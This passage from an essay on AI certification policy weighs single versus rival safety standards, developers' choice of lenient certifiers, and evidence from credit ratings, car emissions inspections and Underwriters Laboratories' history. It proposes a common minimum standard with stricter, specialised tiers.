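| 60% | 28% | 20% | 12% |
| 100% (identical mistakes) | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Having two standards instead of one makes little difference if both cover the same things. If they cover different things, having two is dangerous when developers can choose between them and valuable when developers have to meet both.

The 20% chance of a false pass under a single standard assumes that Pellworth can't try again with another assessor. Suppose the standard has no test that could reveal the problem in 10% of cases, and that in the other 90% an assessor overlooks it one time in nine, which makes 20% in total. If Pellworth can try a second assessor, its chance of a false pass rises to 29%. With a third, it rises to 37%, slightly higher than with two rival standards. Requiring Pellworth to pass two assessments against the same standard would cut the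 chance to 11%, but no number of assessors could cut it below 10%.

### Which certifier a developer picks

A seller gains nothing from an easy certificate if buyers ignore it. *A Model of Forum Shopping* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) analyzes how lenient a certifier a seller can choose and still persuade buyers. Forum shopping originally meant looking for a sympathetic court, and here it means looking for a sympathetic certifier.

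*The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations* (Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, 2006) gives a simple version of the model. A product is worth *a* + *b* + *c* to a buyer, relative to the next-best option. Everyone knows *a*, the product's apparent strength. Nobody knows *b*, its hidden quality, until a certifier examines it. The seller chooses *c*, the concessions it makes to buyers, such as a lower price. Certifiers that give more weight to the seller's profit are more lenient. The seller wants the most lenient certifier that buyers will still believe.

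For example, suppose *b* is equally likely to be anywhere between −£10,000 and £10,000. A famous developer's system has an *a* of −£2,000, so a hospital that knew nothing more would not buy it. A certifier that rejects the worst 20% of systems is just enough to change that, because the systems it passes have an average *b* of £2,000. An unknown start-up's system has an *a* of −£6,000. The start-up needs a certifier that rejects 60%, or it can cut its price by £3,000 and use one that rejects 30%.

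In the model, therefore, strong AI developers choose lenient certifiers and concede little, while weak ones choose strict certifiers and concede more. Both developers in the example use certificates that are only just worth believing. On average the hospital breaks even, and half of the certified systems leave it worse off than before. The result is better if the developer can raise its price when buyers trust the certificate more, because it then has a reason to choose a certifier that gives buyers' interests as much weight as the developer's.

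Today's certificates loosely fit the prediction. Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI use ISO/IEC 42001, which sets no maximum error rate, while several younger companies have gone through AIUC-1's adversarial tests. But the two standards cover different things, so this is only weak evidence for it.

Chiao and colleagues tested the theory on nearly 60 organisations that set technical standards, mostly in computing and telecommunications. As the theory predicts, organisations friendlier to technology owners demanded fewer concessions from them, such as free use of their patents. The pattern was weaker where an organisation had few rivals. With few certifiers, a friendly one may demand large concessions so that buyers will trust its endorsement of weak products. AI has few certifiers now, so the prediction may not hold there yet. The sample left out organisations that had closed.

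A single standard would remove the choice. If it rejected 20% of systems, the start-up would have to cut its price by £4,000 to persuade the hospital. If it rejected 60%, hospitals would gain, but the famous developer would fail three times as often. Lerner and Tirole are sceptical of intervention. They find that regulation can't improve on private choices when products are mildly attractive, and that partial regulation of attractive products makes society worse off. But they count only the interests of sellers and users, which leaves out most of the people who would be harmed if an AI model helped someone attack a power station.

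### What happens when assessors compete

Three large studies suggest that competition makes assessors more lenient. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) examines how Moody's and Standard & Poor's reacted as Fitch, a small rating agency, grew into a serious rival. Fitch's share of bond ratings in the typical industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007, but it grew much faster in some industries than in others. The study used these differences to see how the two older agencies responded between 1995 and 2006.

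Where Fitch gained market share, the older agencies' ratings rose. A 14-percentage-point increase in Fitch's share was associated with a one-step upgrade for about one company in five. That fell to one in nine when the researchers compared each company with itself over time and allowed for changes in its finances. The ratings also became less informative. Companies with a speculative rating were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with a safer rating where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high.

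Becker and Milbourn doubt that companies caused this by shopping for ratings, because the two older agencies rated almost every American corporate bond whether or not the issuer paid. They think competition weakened the agencies' incentive to protect their reputations, since an agency that expects to lose business to a rival has less future profit to protect. In the earlier example, an assessor was tempted to give a false pass to keep £100,000 of Pellworth's business. Exposure would have cost £1 million, which made the expected cost of a false pass £180,000, so honesty was more profitable. If competition halved the cost of exposure to £500,000, the expected cost would fall to £90,000 and lying would be more profitable.

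Fitch did not enter industries at random, so other features of those industries could explain part of the result, although the researchers checked several possibilities. Competition also doesn't always have this effect. Becker and Milbourn cite a study in which ratings of insurance companies improved after a second agency entered the market. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, a study of government debt from 2000 to 2016, found that Moody's and Standard & Poor's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after another agency, DBRS, did.

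Vehicle inspections offer a cleaner test. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million emissions tests at 11,423 private facilities in New York State from 2007 to 2010. Facilities could attract customers by passing their cars, but not by charging less, because the state fixed the price. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return the next year.

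Each extra competitor within 0.2 miles raised a vehicle-testing facility's pass rate by 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points, from an average of 93%. Since only 7% of cars failed, this means about one in a hundred cars that would have failed passed instead. Competition had no effect on facilities that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, which had no customers to lose. The effect was about four times as large at new facilities as at established ones.

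The effect seems small partly because New York's market was already crowded. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) studied more than 15 million inspections of older cars in Chile, where the government decides how many companies may inspect cars in each area. When a new company entered, the chance that a car passed at an existing one rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The pass rate for emissions alone rose by about 5 points from 90%, so inspectors rejected about half as many polluting cars. Air pollution in those areas rose by about 20%. Most of the damage came when a monopoly ended, and further competitors added little. When the researchers applied Bennett and colleagues' method to crowded Santiago, they too found almost no effect.

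On this evidence, a twentieth certification body for ISO/IEC 42001 in Britain might do little harm, because the market already has so many. But accident rates in Chile did not change measurably, perhaps because drivers want working brakes and repair them regardless of the certificate. Hospitals also have their own reasons to want correct doses. Competition is likely to do more harm in audits of catastrophic risk, where neither the developer nor its customers would bear most of the losses.

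The car inspectors in each of these places all applied the same official limits, and the rating agencies also competed with one another. A single AI standard would therefore not solve this problem, but its wording could help. New York's test was easier to manipulate for cars built before 2001, and competition affected the results for those cars but hardly affected newer ones. A standard that specifies the sample size, test cases and pass mark leaves an assessor less room to be generous than one that requires only "appropriate testing".

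Stricter requirements alone may achieve less than intended. Pierce and Snyder's *Discretion and manipulation by experts* found that when a state tightened its emissions limits, more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately.

Barahona and colleagues propose giving each area's inspections to one company, chosen by public tender. Alternatively, the government could assign drivers among several companies, much as the researchers in Gujarat assigned auditors. In AI, either approach would stop developers from shopping among assessors, but a monopoly assessor might tell buyers very little unless its contract required it to publish its results.

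### What could go wrong with one text

A gap in the only standard affects every developer at once. Suppose attackers invent a new way to hide instructions in a referral letter, and each standard has a 10% chance of lacking a test for it. If every system is certified under the same standard, there is a 10% chance that all of them are exposed. If two independent standards each cover half the market, there is an 18% chance that only one half is exposed and a 1% chance that both are. The average number of exposed systems is the same, but with two standards, hospitals using an exposed system could usually switch to one certified under the other standard.

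Rival standards also make gaps easier to notice. Comparing five safety benchmarks on the same answers showed how far such benchmarks can disagree, which nobody could have learned from one alone. Some developers already report only one bias benchmark, which makes such disagreement hard to see. But a standard that everyone uses attracts more critics, who may find its faults sooner than they would a minor standard's.

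Once someone finds a fault in a standard, the text has to be changed. Europe's standard on quality management for high-risk AI took almost three and a half years to get from the Commission's request to legal force, long enough for a developer that releases a model every four months to release ten. Revising a standard should be quicker than writing one, but a committee still has to agree, and companies that have just paid for certification have a reason to oppose new requirements. A rival standard could include the missing test without those companies' agreement.

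Whoever controls a dominant standard can also profit from it. Chiao and colleagues describe how an industry association approved a design for moving data inside personal computers in 1992, after its members had certified that they knew of no patents it would infringe. According to the US Federal Trade Commission, manufacturers had sold 1.4 million computers with the design before one member, Dell, began claiming that others were infringing its patent. Dell settled in 1995 and agreed not to enforce the patent. An AI company that held a patent on a compulsory testing method could try the same thing. Even without a patent, it could gain by writing tests that its own models pass easily.

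### How other laboratories got into Underwriters Laboratories' market

In America, Underwriters Laboratories (UL) both wrote safety standards for electrical goods and tested against them. The government supported its position in the 1970s, when the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the workplace safety regulator, required independent approval of certain equipment and named UL and one other laboratory, Factory Mutual, in its rules.

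MET, a small laboratory in Baltimore, first applied for equal status in 1974. Compliance Engineering Magazine's *Lenny and Goliath* (1995), an account sympathetic to MET, reports that MET sued in 1982, that OSHA agreed to change its rules but missed its own deadline, and that MET sued again in 1987. A judge gave the agency 120 days. The new rule, in the Federal Register (1988), deleted the two names from 23 provisions and let any "nationally recognized testing laboratory" do the work. To qualify, a laboratory had to show OSHA that it was competent, independent of manufacturers and users, able to inspect factories and fair in handling complaints. OSHA recognised MET in May 1989, 15 years after its first application.

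The rule increased the number of assessors but not the number of standards, since OSHA kept its references to UL's written standards. By 1995 more than ten laboratories could certify at least some products. Customers could compare quotes, prices had fallen and waiting times were much shorter. But UL still had at least 80% of the market for certifying electrical appliances and equipment.

UL's hold on the market came from regulation as well as customers' habits. OSHA (1995) records that UL received temporary recognition in 1988 and kept it while the agency considered renewing it. During that time, according to Compliance Engineering Magazine, UL could use a new standard immediately, while MET had to wait months or years for OSHA's approval. Courts had held in some cases that manufacturers should use the latest standards, so MET feared that the delays would drive its customers back to UL.

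OSHA also found it hard to discipline UL, the dominant laboratory. OSHA's lead auditor concluded that several UL programmes, which let manufacturers do some of the testing, appeared to go beyond the agency's rules. Closing UL would have disrupted billions of dollars of trade, and there was no proof that the programmes had endangered anyone. In March 1995 OSHA published an interpretation of the rules that accommodated the programmes. A government that relied on one assessor for all frontier AI could face the same choice between closing the assessor and accommodating its practices.

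The lower prices and shorter waits favour open markets, but they do not show that safety held up, because lenient laboratories would also be quick and cheap. OSHA expected no loss of protection for workers, and its conditions for entry make the comparison with New York's car inspectors imperfect. The history is better evidence of the power one organisation holds when a regulator writes its name into the rules, since competitors needed many years to get equal treatment even with a court order.

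### A common minimum with stricter tiers

One compromise is to make every developer meet the same minimum standard and let rival organisations offer stricter certificates. California considered having both minimum and advanced standards but dropped the idea.

In the opening example, suppose hospitals require the minimum certificate plus one of two higher ones. Pellworth can shop around by trying for both higher certificates, but it can't avoid the minimum. Even if each higher certificate also misses the problem 20% of the time, Pellworth would get a false pass only 7% of the time (0.2 × 0.36), provided the three certificates' errors are independent. About 95% of safe systems would still pass, compared with 90% if two certificates were compulsory.

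Most of this gain disappears if the tiers repeat the minimum standard's tests. If each higher assessment misses 60% of the problems that the minimum missed, and the two are otherwise independent, the chance of a false pass is 17%, barely better than with the minimum alone. A higher tier should therefore look for different problems. If the minimum requires testing on 5,000 ordinary letters, one tier might specialise in children's doses and another in hidden instructions. Testing another 5,000 ordinary letters would add much less.

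Tiers could also speed up revision. A private organisation could add a test for a new attack within weeks, and the minimum standard could adopt it later if it worked. OSHA's 1988 rule similarly let a laboratory ask to use its own standard, provided the agency judged that it gave adequate protection. The minimum standard could also separate its lasting requirements from a list of tests that a small technical group updates every few months, but that group would need the same protection from developers' influence as the main committee.

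Lerner and Tirole's model suggests that an unknown start-up would pay for a strict voluntary certificate to win over doubtful hospitals, while a famous developer might stop at the minimum because its customers already trust it. The companies with the most powerful AI models could then have the weakest certificates. For frontier developers, the minimum would have to be strict enough on its own, or the law would have to require a second, different assessment from an assessor the developer did not choose.
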